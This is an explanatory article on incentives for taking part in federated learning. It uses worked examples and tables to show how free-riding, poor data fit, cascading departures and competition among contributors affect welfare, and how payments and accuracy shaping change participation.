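# Incentives for Joining Federated Learning and Their Effect on Welfare Across Groups of Contributors

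## Federated learning and the decision to take part

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate holders keep to themselves. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own records and returns the updated copy, so nobody has to gather the raw records in one place. Researchers at Google introduced the name in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, because phones hold a lot of useful but private data. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since taken an interest because law or commercial secrecy often stops them from pooling their records.

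Data holders can refuse to take part, and taking part has downsides for them. Whoever runs the training therefore has to consider how raising the reward affects who joins, how much data they give, and which kinds of holder end up better off. A *contributor* is any person, device or organisation that holds data and may take part (called a client, agent or participant in many papers). The *organiser* runs the training and sets the rewards (called the server or platform in much of the literature).

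### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, called their method federated averaging. It works in rounds. The organiser picks a random fraction *C* of the contributors and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen contributor measures how wrong the model is on a small batch of its own examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until it has gone through its data a set number of times. Then it sends its version back. The organiser averages the versions, and the average is the starting point for the next round. If every contributor takes part, the averaging step is

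$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1},$$

where $w^k_{t+1}$ is the version from contributor *k*, $n_k$ is the number of examples that *k* holds, and *n* is the total. A contributor with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100, so a group with a lot of data pulls the shared model towards its own needs.

Phones train repeatedly on their own data between exchanges to reduce communication. They upload slowly, but their processors are fast relative to the small dataset each one holds. Doing more local training between exchanges cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

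McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, then averaged their parameters. When the models started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When they had the same starting parameters and each trained on 600 separate examples, the averaged model did clearly better on the full training set than either model alone. This improvement illustrates, on a small scale, what a contributor can gain by joining federated learning.

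### Many devices or a few organisations

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates federations of devices ("cross-device"), with up to ten billion possible contributors, from federations of organisations ("cross-silo"), typically with 2 to 100. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) makes much the same distinction. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and 5% or more of the phones in a round are expected to drop out. An organisation is identifiable by name and nearly always available for every round. An organiser can negotiate a contract with five companies, but not with the owners of thirty million phones.

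Low participation in federated learning can have very little to do with incentives. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reported on a Japanese language model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, that was trained over 38 days in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. In that time 35.5 million phones were available, meaning plugged in, on wi-fi and with enough battery, and 8.5 million of them (23.9%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it, so the gap is not explained by owners opting out, although they can.

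In Google's newer system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it to sealed server hardware that runs only programs published in advance. The first training run on the Japanese model used all 17.8 million uploads received over about six days. The data leaves the phone, which older definitions of federated learning ruled out. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a definition based on the contributor's control over its data, wherever the data is stored.

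Five drug companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) jointly tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the drug molecules bound to them. Apheris, which supplies federated-learning technology, coordinated the work. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the companies trained on more than 20,000 private structures in total, each inside its own computing environment, and only parameters went into the average. Apheris' *Federated Learning* says each company contributed several thousand structures. Science News independently reported the partnership in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* (2025), but the accuracy results come from Apheris. Members who take part receive the joint model, which beat the strongest public model by 10 to 11 percentage points on 1,056 private structures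 held back for testing. It also beat every model tuned on one company's data alone. This second comparison should matter most to a company deciding whether to join, since its alternative is a model tuned only on its own data.

### What joining costs and what it brings

Training takes processor time and electricity, and sending models back and forth takes bandwidth. The data may also need labels before it is useful. Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, in *Incentives in Federated Learning* (2023), mention contributors who label images by hand, at a cost that is usually known. Text typed on a phone keyboard needs no hand labelling, because a model learning to predict the next word can use the word the owner typed next as the label.

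Among the drawbacks of joining, the risk to privacy is the hardest to value. The altered model that a contributor sends back can reveal the data it was trained on. McMahan and colleagues noted that with a very simple language model based on word counts, a single update can reveal exactly which words the owner typed. Cryptographic methods that show the organiser only the sum of many updates reduce the risk, as does adding random noise. However, in 2024 Daly and colleagues still listed contributors' limited ability to verify what happens on the server as an open problem. Business rivals also worry that a competitor who contributes less will get the same model.

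In return for taking part, a contributor gets a better model, money, or both. The organiser can also give contributors models of different quality, depending on what each contributed. Avent and colleagues thought this option especially relevant among competitors. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) point out in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* that each contributor bears its own costs, while the benefits are often late, uncertain and shared with everyone else.

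### Utility and the choice to join

Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, write the utility of contributor *i*, its net gain from taking part, as

$$u_i(s) = a_i(s) - c_i(s_i) + p_i(s).$$

The list $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ records how much data each of the *n* contributors gives. The benefit $a_i$ depends on the whole list, because everybody's data goes into the model, while the cost $c_i$ depends only on the contributor's own amount. The payment $p_i$ is positive for a contributor who receives money and negative for one who pays. (One well-known payment rule rests on the Shapley value, a contributor's average added value over all orders of joining.) More data normally raises the benefit at a falling rate, and Alkarmi and colleagues use

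$$a_i(s) = 1 - \Big(1 + \sum_j w_{ij}s_j\Big)^{-\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1,$$

where $w_{ij}$ measures how useful *j*'s data is to *i*. If *j* types in Japanese and *i* in English, $w_{ij}$ is presumably near zero, and *j*'s data barely helps *i* however much of it there is. The utility formula puts accuracy, electricity and privacy on a single scale, which is a large simplification, and most of the theory depends on it.

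A *group* is a set of contributors who share a trait that matters for training, such as the amount or kind of data they hold, what it costs them to give it, or the population they come from. Many papers say *type*. A group's *participation level* is how far it takes part, and researchers use the phrase for three different quantities:

- the share of members who join at all, like the 23.9% of Gboard phones;
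- the chance that a member joins a given round, which in plain federated averaging is the fraction *C*;
- the amount of data that a contributor uses, or the share of its data.

*Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) treats participation as a choice of how much data to contribute. In one of its experiments, on handwritten digits, three of five contributors settled at their maximum and two at their minimum. "Full participation" can therefore mean either that every member joins or that every contributor gives all its data. Contributors may also change their decisions during training. In the model of *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026), each contributor whom the organiser samples in a round chooses its amount of data afresh and pays for it.

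A small example from Murhekar and colleagues illustrates the remaining definitions. Two groups, each acting as a single contributor, share a model worth $8 - 1/(s_1+s_2)$ to each group. A unit of data costs 5 for group 1 and 4 for group 2, and there are no payments yet.

The *outside option* is what a contributor gets by staying out, usually a model trained on its own data alone. On its own, group 2 would do best with 0.5 units of data, for a utility of 8 − 2 − 2 = 4. Group 1, whose data costs more, would use about 0.45 units and reach about 3.53. Taking part is *individually rational* if no contributor does worse by joining than by taking its outside option. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, require only that utility not be negative. Alkarmi and colleagues require it to be at least as high as the best a contributor could do alone. Their test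 is clearly the better one for contributors with useful data of their own, since a drug company, for example, can always tune the public model on its own structures.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the example it is (0, 0.5), where group 1 contributes nothing and group 2 contributes half a unit. At that point a little more data is worth 4 per unit to each group. Group 2's cost is also 4 per unit, so it has no reason to change its contribution. Group 1's cost is 5 per unit, so it free-rides on group 2's data.

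All of this assumes that the organiser knows the costs are 5 and 4. Often it has to ask the groups for their costs, and a group that expects compensation has a motive to exaggerate them. A reward rule secures *truthful reporting* (economists say incentive compatibility) if no contributor can gain by misstating its costs or its data. In the strong version, honesty is a contributor's best choice whatever the others report. In weaker versions, honesty is guaranteed to be the best choice only if the others are honest too.

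### Adding up welfare

*Welfare*, without further qualification, is the benefits of all contributors minus their costs:

$$W(s) = \sum_i \big[a_i(s) - c_i(s_i)\big].$$

Payments between contributors cancel out in the sum of utilities, because one contributor's gain is another's loss. The sum does not reflect who bears the costs. One alternative measure is the utility of the worst-off contributor alone. Another is the product of the utilities, which penalises outcomes that leave any contributor with very little. Economists call this product Nash welfare, which is a separate concept from Nash equilibrium.

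The three measures can rank the same outcomes differently. The table applies them to four pairs of contributions in the two-group example. Murhekar and colleagues compare the first row, the Nash equilibrium, with the third. The other two rows follow from the same formulas.

| Data from groups 1 and 2 | Utility of group 1 | Utility of group 2 | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
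| 0 and 0.5 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 24.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 and 0.7 | 6.57 | 3.77 | **10.34** | 24.78 | 3.77 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 5.33 | 4.73 | 10.07 | **25.24** | 4.73 |
| 0.3 and 0.375 | 5.02 | 5.02 | 10.04 | 25.19 | **5.02** |

The outcome (0, 0.7) ranks first by the sum because group 2 has the lower data cost, so the total cost is lowest when it supplies everything. The same outcome ranks last by the worst-off measure, below even the equilibrium, while the row in which the two groups bear equal costs ranks first. The outcome (0.2, 0.4) ranks first by the product, but only by a very small margin. At (0, 0.7), group 2's utility is 3.77, which is well above zero but below the 4 it could have had alone, so it would opt out even though this outcome has the highest total welfare.

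All three measures belong to one family, the *p-mean*, which for positive utilities is

$$W_p = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

The power mean of contributors' utilities, with exponent *p*, gives more weight to the worst-off as *p* falls. At *p* = 1 it is the average utility, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum if the number of contributors is fixed. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the *n*-th root of the product of the *n* utilities, and as *p* approaches minus infinity it approaches the lowest utility. The sum gives each group weight in proportion to its size, while the lowest utility does not depend on how many contributors have it.

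### Two meanings of "budget"

Payments can make group 2 accept the outcome it would otherwise reject. If the groups stick to (0, 0.7) and group 1 pays 1.4 to group 2, each has a utility of 5.17, which is better than the equal split for both and well above their outside options. Getting the groups to stick to those amounts is a separate problem. Because the money comes entirely from within the federation, the payments sum to zero, $\sum_i p_i = 0$, a property called *budget balance*. Alkarmi and colleagues also define a weak form, in which the sum may be negative and the organiser keeps the surplus.

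A *fixed budget* is an amount of outside money that total rewards may not exceed. Confusingly, Tu and colleagues and *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021) call this budget balance too. If an organiser with 12 to spend pays three contributors 3, 5 and 2, the total of 10 meets their definition but not the zero-sum one, which requires payments to add up to 0.

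An organiser with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between groups. Under budget balance, charges on other contributors fund every reward, and those who are charged may prefer to leave. The organiser cannot always choose freely between the two arrangements. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) concludes that, in its setting, a rule needs outside money if it is to make honest reporting the best choice whatever others report and also come close to the efficient outcome.

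## Why contributors hold back data or stay out

The right reward depends on why contributors hold back data or stay out. Some want a good shared model but would rather let others supply the data, and paying them for each unit of data can change their minds. Others could train a better model alone, and paying them to accept the shared one may cost more than it brings in. Contributors may also leave because others have left, or stay out because the model would help their competitors.

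### Free-riding

Suppose ten identical contributors share a model that is worth $1 - 1/(1+S)$ to each of them, where $S$ is the total amount of data. A unit of data costs 0.01 to whoever supplies it. More data raises the model's value to each contributor at a rate of $1/(1+S)^2$ per unit, which is the derivative of the benefit. A contributor who considers only itself keeps adding data until that rate has fallen to its own cost:

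$$\frac{1}{(1+S)^2} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1+S = 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = 9.$$

The ten then have a total benefit of 9 and a total cost of 0.09, so welfare is 8.91. But each unit of data benefits all ten contributors, so welfare, $10\,(1 - 1/(1+S)) - 0.01S$, is highest where ten times the individual gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{10}{(1+S)^2} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1+S = \sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad S \approx 30.6.$$

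Benefits are now 9.68 and costs 0.31, so welfare is 9.38. In equilibrium the contributors supply less than a third of the best amount of data, but they lose only 5% of the welfare, because each additional unit of data adds less benefit than the one before.

The first equation also applies to a contributor training alone, who would stop at 9 units too. Joining therefore lowers the contributor's cost but doesn't improve the model it gets. If the ten split the 9 units equally, each has a utility of 0.891, against 0.81 alone. A hundred such contributors would still supply only 9 units in total, although the best amount would be 99, and they would lose 8% of the achievable welfare.

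An agreement to supply the best amount would not hold by itself. If all ten contributors give 3.06 units, each has a utility of 0.938, but one that gives nothing while the other nine still give 3.06 gets 0.965. An *externality* is the benefit or harm that one contributor's data brings to the others. At the best amount, one more unit is worth 0.009 to the other nine together. If the organiser pays each contributor 0.009 per unit, the net cost of a unit falls to 0.001, and the contributors choose to supply 30.6 units in total.

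Small differences in cost can make the burden very uneven. Suppose data costs one of the ten contributors 0.009 per unit and still costs the others 0.01. The contributor with the lower cost adds data until the total reaches 9.54 units. Another unit is then worth only 0.009 to each contributor, less than it would cost the other nine, so they give nothing. They each have a utility of 0.905, while the supplier has 0.819, exactly what it would have had alone. The nine therefore have good reason to stay, while the supplier, whose data the federation depends on, has the least reason to join.

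Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, studied contributors who each want to reach a target accuracy while contributing as little data as possible, and who do not value accuracy beyond the target. They call an arrangement a *stable equilibrium* if everyone reaches their target and nobody could give less and still reach it. In an *envy-free* equilibrium, nobody could swap contributions with someone who gives less and still reach their target.

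Because everyone has to reach their target, free-riding in this setting raises the total amount of data instead of lowering it. Blum and colleagues construct a case with $k$ contributors in which one of them, the core, holds data that overlaps with everybody else's, while the others' data overlap only through the core. Everyone can reach their target with the fewest samples if the core takes roughly $\sqrt{k}$. But the core reaches its own target as soon as anyone else contributes, so it has no reason to take that many. The others then have to collect their own data, and the total comes to about $k$ samples. With 100 contributors, that means very roughly 100 samples instead of 10. Envy-free equilibria have the same problem.

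There may also be no stable equilibrium. For example, three contributors can each take one sample or none. A sample from contributor 1 is enough for contributors 1 and 2, a sample from 2 is enough for 2 and 3, and a sample from 3 is enough for 3 and 1. If only one contributor takes a sample, another doesn't have enough data. If two or three take samples, at least one of them could stop and rely on another's sample. Blum and colleagues prove that a stable equilibrium exists if accuracy responds smoothly to data, meaning that each contributor's accuracy improves at no less than some minimum rate with its own data and at no more than some maximum rate with other contributors' data.

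Their most useful result for predicting who will free-ride applies when accuracy is a weighted sum of everyone's data. If all the accuracy targets are equal and the weights are symmetric (plus a technical condition), then in the best stable equilibrium, contributors either give nothing or give exactly what would be best for the givers as a group. If each contributor's own data counts for more toward their accuracy than everyone else's combined, everyone gives something and the equilibrium wastes no data. The likely free-riders are therefore contributors whose data has close substitutes elsewhere in the federation, such as a hospital whose patients are similar to those of other members.

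Plain federated averaging leaves contributors a lot of room to free-ride. Blum and colleagues gave four simulated contributors 1,600 training images each of handwritten characters, with mostly hard images for two of them and mostly easy ones for the other two. Each had a target of 70% accuracy. When all four used all their data, they all reached the target within ten passes in each of 100 runs. When one contributor, picked at random, used only a quarter of its data, it still reached 70% in 94% of runs, although none of the four could have done so alone with half of its data or less. Under another training method, which shifts the work towards contributors who have not yet reached their target, it did so in 45% of runs. The organiser can therefore discourage free-riding without paying anyone, at least when contributors have a fixed target. A company that wants the most accurate model it can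 get has more to lose by cutting its data.

### Poor fit

Unlike free-riders, contributors whose data differs from the rest may not want the shared model, since training on other people's data can make it work less well for them. *Data heterogeneity* means differences in the distribution, amount or quality of contributors' data. *Federated learning in medicine* (Sheller, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) presented federated learning as a tool for collaboration between medical institutions. But patients and procedures vary between hospitals, and *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) starts with a hospital that has to decide whether the others' models would reduce or increase its error.

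In the simplest version of their theory, each player wants to estimate an average for its own population, such as how well a treatment works on its own patients. It has $n$ noisy samples. If it works alone, its expected squared error is $\mu_e/n$, where $\mu_e$ measures the noise. If $M$ players with $n$ samples each average their estimates, the error of each is

$$\frac{\mu_e}{Mn} + \sigma^2\,\frac{M-1}{M},$$

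where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true averages differ between players. The first term shrinks as more players join, because noise averages out. The second term grows, because the shared estimate drifts away from each player's own population. The balance tips at $n = \mu_e/\sigma^2$. Players with fewer samples than that all do best together, and players with more all do best alone.

Donahue and Kleinberg work through cases with $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so the tipping point is 10 samples. When three players have 5 samples each, each player's error is 2 alone and 1.33 together. When they have 25 samples each, it is 0.4 alone and 0.8 together. The table shows a mixed case in which players a and b have 5 samples each and player c has 25. The last column is the sum of the three players' errors.

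| Who trains together | Error of a | Error of b | Error of c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 4.40 |
| a and b | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 | **3.40** |
| b and c | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 | 4.11 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 | 3.51 |

Player c would like to train with one of the small players, a or b, but each of them prefers the other. The only stable outcome is for a and b to train together without c, which also gives the lowest total error. If an organiser paid c to join, all three models would get slightly worse, whereas in the free-riding example, paying for more data raised welfare.

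A better remedy is to give players different models. Donahue and Kleinberg let each player mix the shared model with its own in the proportion that suits it best. No player then gains by leaving alone, although several might gain by leaving together. In their example, three players have 30 samples each and one has 300, and all four would rather train alone than use a single shared model. With mixing, the three small players do slightly better without the large player, with an error of 0.278 compared with 0.280 when everyone joins. If each player can also choose a separate weight for every other player's model, the small players' error falls to 0.269 and the large player's to 0.0325, and all four do best when everyone joins.

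These results assume no cost of taking part, and players need to know $\mu_e$ and $\sigma^2$ to set the best weights. The theory is also better at explaining why contributors with a lot of data leave than why groups with unusual data do. Each player knows how many samples it has but not how far its population is from the rest, so it decides based on its expected error. If its population turns out to be very unusual, the shared model may serve it much worse than it expected.

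A shared model can be much less accurate than the models contributors train alone. In *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025), federated averaging reached only 28.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset of small photographs, while contributors training alone reached 58.5% and those collaborating only with similar contributors reached 63.9%. By contrast, the joint model was the better one for the drug companies that tuned OpenFold3, so whether a shared model suits its contributors has to be measured in each case.

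Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022), in *To Federate or Not to Federate*, tried to keep a single shared model while making it attractive to as many contributors as possible. Their method increased the number of contributors with a reason to use the shared model by 30 to 55% compared with standard training. A later version of the work, *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (2024), renamed the method MaxFL and let contributors leave during training. MaxFL chooses the model parameters $w$ to minimise

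$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma\big(F_i(w) - \rho_i\big),$$

where $F_i(w)$ is the shared model's error on contributor *i*'s data and $\rho_i$ is the most error that *i* will accept. Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 (not the $\sigma^2$ of the previous model), so the sum roughly counts the dissatisfied contributors. Because the curve is steepest where $F_i(w) = \rho_i$, training pays most attention to contributors who are close to changing their minds. It pays little attention to those who are already happy and to those who are very hard to please.

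Cho and colleagues simulated 100 contributors with pictures of clothing and 500 with handwritten characters. From the tenth of 200 rounds, contributors could opt in or out depending on whether the shared model beat one they had briefly trained alone. At the end, the model from federated averaging met this requirement for 4% of contributors on clothing and 2% on handwriting. MaxFL raised these shares to 37% and 25%. It also raised average accuracy from 44% to 71% on clothing and from 35% to 57% on handwriting, partly because it had more contributors left to learn from. The method that Blum and colleagues used to reduce free-riding met the requirement for only 4% and 1%, so a remedy for free-riding does little for contributors whom the shared model fits poorly.

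Even with MaxFL, most contributors still preferred their own model. Those who can fall back on their own model gain little from a switch from federated averaging to MaxFL. When new contributors in another clothing test used whichever model suited them better, accuracy was 98.8% with MaxFL and 98.5% with federated averaging. Most of the benefit seems to go to the organiser, which keeps more contributors. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that MaxFL may worsen performance for a few contributors to satisfy more of the rest. A small group with unusual data could well be among those few, and a model of its own or one shared with similar contributors would serve it better.

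### Chains of departures

One contributor's departure can give the next a reason to leave. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a case in which the contributor with the most data gains nothing from the others, so it trains alone. The contributor with the second most data had been gaining only from the first, so it leaves too, and this continues until nobody is collaborating.

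In George Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for used cars, buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw. The average car gets worse, the price falls, and more owners withdraw. Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) build on this account in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*. They show that contributors can withdraw in the same way when their data differ in quality and the organiser cannot see that quality.

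In the model of Capitaine and colleagues, everyone wants to make predictions about the same target population, but contributor *j*'s data is off target by an amount $\theta_j$. A low $\theta_j$ means good data. Contributors value accuracy equally and have the same cost per sample. They judge a model by a guaranteed bound on its error, which gets worse as the average $\theta$ of the pooled data rises and better as the amount of data grows. If the organiser knows every $\theta_j$, welfare is highest when everyone joins. Only the contributors with the best data supply any, and the rest get the model for nothing. In a slightly simplified version of this arrangement, each of the $L$ suppliers gives

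$$n_j = \frac{\bar N}{L} + \frac{2a}{c}\,\big(\theta_j - \bar\theta\big),$$

where $\bar N$ is the total amount needed, $a$ the value of accuracy, $c$ the cost of a sample, and $\bar\theta$ the suppliers' average. This is the most that each supplier will give before it prefers to train alone. Suppliers with worse data give more, because they gain more from being in the pool.

When the organiser has to ask contributors about the quality of their data, they all claim to have the best, because the rule requires less from such contributors. Take three suppliers with $\theta$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and suppose that $2a/c$ is 100 and the average request is 50 samples. With honest answers, they would give 40, 50 and 60 samples, which are also their limits. If all three claim 0.1, the organiser asks each for 50, and the first supplier leaves because its limit is 40. The average $\theta$ of the other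 two is 0.25, so their limits are now 45 and 55 samples. A request for 50 drives out the second supplier as well, and only the one with the worst data remains. (The full rule also changes the total amount as contributors leave, which this example ignores.) Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium without randomised choices, either nobody joins or only the contributor with the worst data does.

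In Donahue and Kleinberg's example, player c had reason to train separately because of poor fit alone, and doing so did not reduce total welfare. Here the collapse is a loss because everyone could have been better off together. It also keeps out contributors with good data, whom the organiser would most like to keep. The proof assumes a naive rule that accepts whatever contributors claim, and equal costs and values for everyone. It shows that a federation can collapse in this way, but not how often real ones do.

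Capitaine and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which depends on each contributor's effect on everybody else and makes honesty that contributor's best choice. Some contributors would have to receive money, so an organiser that cannot make payments cannot use this rule. The organiser can instead ask each contributor for a small number of samples, compare them with a few from the target population, and estimate $\theta_j$ itself. It then sets its requests slightly in each contributor's favour, so that an error in the estimate does not drive anyone out.

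With such checks, it is a Nash equilibrium with high probability for everyone to join, although groups of contributors might still gain by leaving together. The checks also require contributors to share some raw data, which many federations were set up to avoid.

Departures can also begin with a legal request. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR recognise a "right to be forgotten", and *federated unlearning* is a way to remove a contributor's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Right to be Forgotten*, found that unlearning does the most harm to remaining contributors whose data resembles the departing contributor's. In their experiments, performance for these contributors fell by up to 13.34%. They then have less reason to stay, and if they leave, others with similar data lose out too. The experiments measured the drop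 in performance, but this cascade of withdrawals is a prediction. A group with few members is probably the most exposed, because each departure removes a large share of the data like theirs.

Shao and colleagues propose that the organiser offer each remaining contributor a price per unit of participation, meaning the share of its data that it uses in unlearning. The contributor weighs the payment against its costs and any loss of performance. In tests on news articles and photographs, the payments reduced the damage to the worst-affected contributor by 10.05%. The price depends on how much a contributor helps to remove the old data and keep the overall model stable, so a contributor that has lost a lot but can help little with either may get only a small payment.

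### Competition between contributors

Companies may have a further reason to hold back even if the shared model suits them and nobody free-rides, because their data also improves the services of their rivals. Two private clinics that jointly train a model to detect eye disease, for example, may be competing for the same patients. Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, model firms that earn more as the shared model improves but lose out to competitors when they contribute more than those competitors do. Each firm chooses how much synthetic data to generate and add to its own small dataset. The net loss from competition for firm *n* is

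$$\sum_{n' \neq n} \gamma_{n,n'}\,(\phi_{n'} - \xi)\,(\epsilon_{n'} - \epsilon_n).$$

The number $\gamma_{n,n'}$ measures how strongly firms *n* and *n'* compete. Firm *n*'s error on its own data, $\epsilon_n$, falls as the firm adds data, and Nguyen and colleagues treat a lower error as a larger contribution. Rival *n'* earns $\phi_{n'}$ for each unit of the gap between the two firms' errors and pays $\xi$ per unit in compensation. These payments are budget-balanced.

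If $\phi$ is the same for every firm, the firms' competitive gains and losses cancel out, so competition lowers total welfare only by discouraging firms from generating data. The table shows results for ten simulated firms on three image-recognition tasks, from easiest to hardest. Each number is the gain in welfare over a federation with no synthetic data and no competition.

| Task | No competition | Weak competition, no payments | Weak competition, payments | Strong competition, no payments | Strong competition, payments |
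|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 55.1 | 48.9 | 50.8 | 7.1 | 18.0 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 87.0 | 78.7 | 81.2 | 14.1 | 32.6 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 413.4 | 399.4 | 403.8 | 237.8 | 305.7 |

Under strong competition, payments recovered between 23% and 39% of the welfare lost to competition. Under moderate competition, raising the payment rate from 10 to 200 increased the amount of synthetic data by 107% in the clothing task and by 33% in the hardest task. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the learning curves to real training runs but chose the revenues and the strength of competition themselves, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

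The firms in this model can generate less synthetic data, but they cannot withhold their real data. No firm's utility fell below zero at any payment rate that Nguyen and colleagues tested, but this does not show that firms do better by joining than by training alone. Firms have the strongest reason to stay out when they have better data than their rivals and sell to the same customers. A company in a different market can contribute the same data without strengthening its competitors.

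Compensation from rivals can bring such firms in, but a rival that has to pay more for a contribution than it gains from it will leave. Nguyen and colleagues therefore require that $\xi$ never exceed $\phi_{n'}$. They cite a 2014 Spanish law that made news aggregators pay publishers for links and excerpts. The fees exceeded the service's value to Google, which closed Google News in Spain.

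## Rewarding contributors with a better model

Hospitals with valuable data may have no funds to pay one another, and a government agency that brings firms together may be unable to pay them out of taxes. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the model itself as the reward, with a better version for those who contribute more valuable data. The organiser can make a worse version by training on only part of the data or by adding noise. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the organiser can give out rewards worth far more in total than a single copy. But giving a contributor a worse version wastes accuracy that the organiser could have provided almost for free.

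### Accuracy shaping

Sim and colleagues took the amount of data as given. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, asked how much more data this kind of reward could induce contributors to collect. In their model, all contributors want to solve the same problem and draw examples from the same source, so all examples are equally useful. Each example costs contributor *i* an amount $c_i$, which the organiser knows or can check. A contributor's benefit is the accuracy of the model it receives. Contributors send their examples to the organiser, which trains the models and returns one to each contributor.

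The rule starts from what a contributor would do alone. Karimireddy and colleagues use a simplified accuracy curve,

$$a(m) = a_{opt} - 2\sqrt{k/m},$$

where *m* is the number of examples, $a_{opt}$ the best achievable accuracy and *k* the difficulty of the problem. (Accuracy is zero where the formula would make it negative.) One more example raises accuracy by $\sqrt{k}\,m^{-3/2}$, and a contributor working alone stops when this gain has fallen to its cost, at $m^* = k^{1/3}c^{-2/3}$. Suppose that $a_{opt}$ is 0.95, *k* is 1 and an example costs 0.001. The contributor then stops at 100 examples. Its model is 75% accurate, its data has cost 0.1, and its utility is 0.65.

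If ten such contributors all get the shared model unconditionally, they free-ride and collect only 100 examples between them. Under *accuracy shaping*, the organiser instead makes each contributor's accuracy depend on its own contribution:

$$a_i = \begin{cases} a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\ a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max} \\ a\big(\sum_j m_j\big) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max} \end{cases}$$

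Up to 100 examples, the contributor gets a model only as accurate as one it could train on its own data. Beyond that, each example raises the model's accuracy by slightly more than the example costs (ε is a very small number). At 200 examples, another one would add only 0.00035 to the accuracy of a model trained only on the contributor's data, about a third of the example's cost. Under the rule, it adds just over 0.001, so the contributor keeps adding data.

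The rule runs out when the promised accuracy reaches that of a model trained on everyone's data, because the organiser has nothing better to offer. With ten identical contributors and ε close to zero, this happens where

$$0.75 + 0.001\,(m - 100) = 0.95 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{10m}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 261.$$

The ten contributors collect about 2,610 examples in total, and each gets a model that is 91% accurate. As more contributors join, the shared model's accuracy approaches 95% and the number of examples each contributor collects approaches 300, three times what they would collect alone.

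Karimireddy and colleagues prove that contributing $m_i^{\max}$ is a Nash equilibrium and that, as ε approaches zero, no other rule can get more data from contributors while keeping participation individually rational. The contributor in the example can get a utility of 0.65 by working alone, so it will accept a cost of at most 0.26 for a model worth 0.91, and the rule imposes that full cost. At the equilibrium everyone gets the full shared model, and the worse versions serve only to deter contributors from giving less.

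Accuracy shaping can also produce a model that nobody would train alone. If an example costs 0.05 instead of 0.001, a contributor working alone always spends more than its model is worth, and under unconditional sharing nobody collects anything. With accuracy shaping, ten contributors can collect about 16 examples each and get a model with 79% accuracy. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to collect nothing, because a contributor has no extra accuracy to earn if nobody else contributes. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the organiser prevent this by committing to collect some data itself.

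### Who benefits from the extra data

Accuracy shaping leaves contributors no better off than if they worked alone. In the example with ten contributors, each has a utility of 0.91 − 0.26 = 0.65, the same as it would have alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this equality holds for every contributor, even if costs differ. All the benefit of collaboration goes into making the model more accurate. The table compares four arrangements for the ten contributors, assuming that they split the data equally.

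| Arrangement | Examples from each | Accuracy | Utility of each | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trains alone | 100 | 75% | 0.65 | 6.50 |
| Unconditional sharing | 10 | 75% | 0.74 | 7.40 |
| Highest welfare | 46 | 86% | 0.81 | **8.11** |
| Accuracy shaping | 261 | **91%** | 0.65 | 6.50 |

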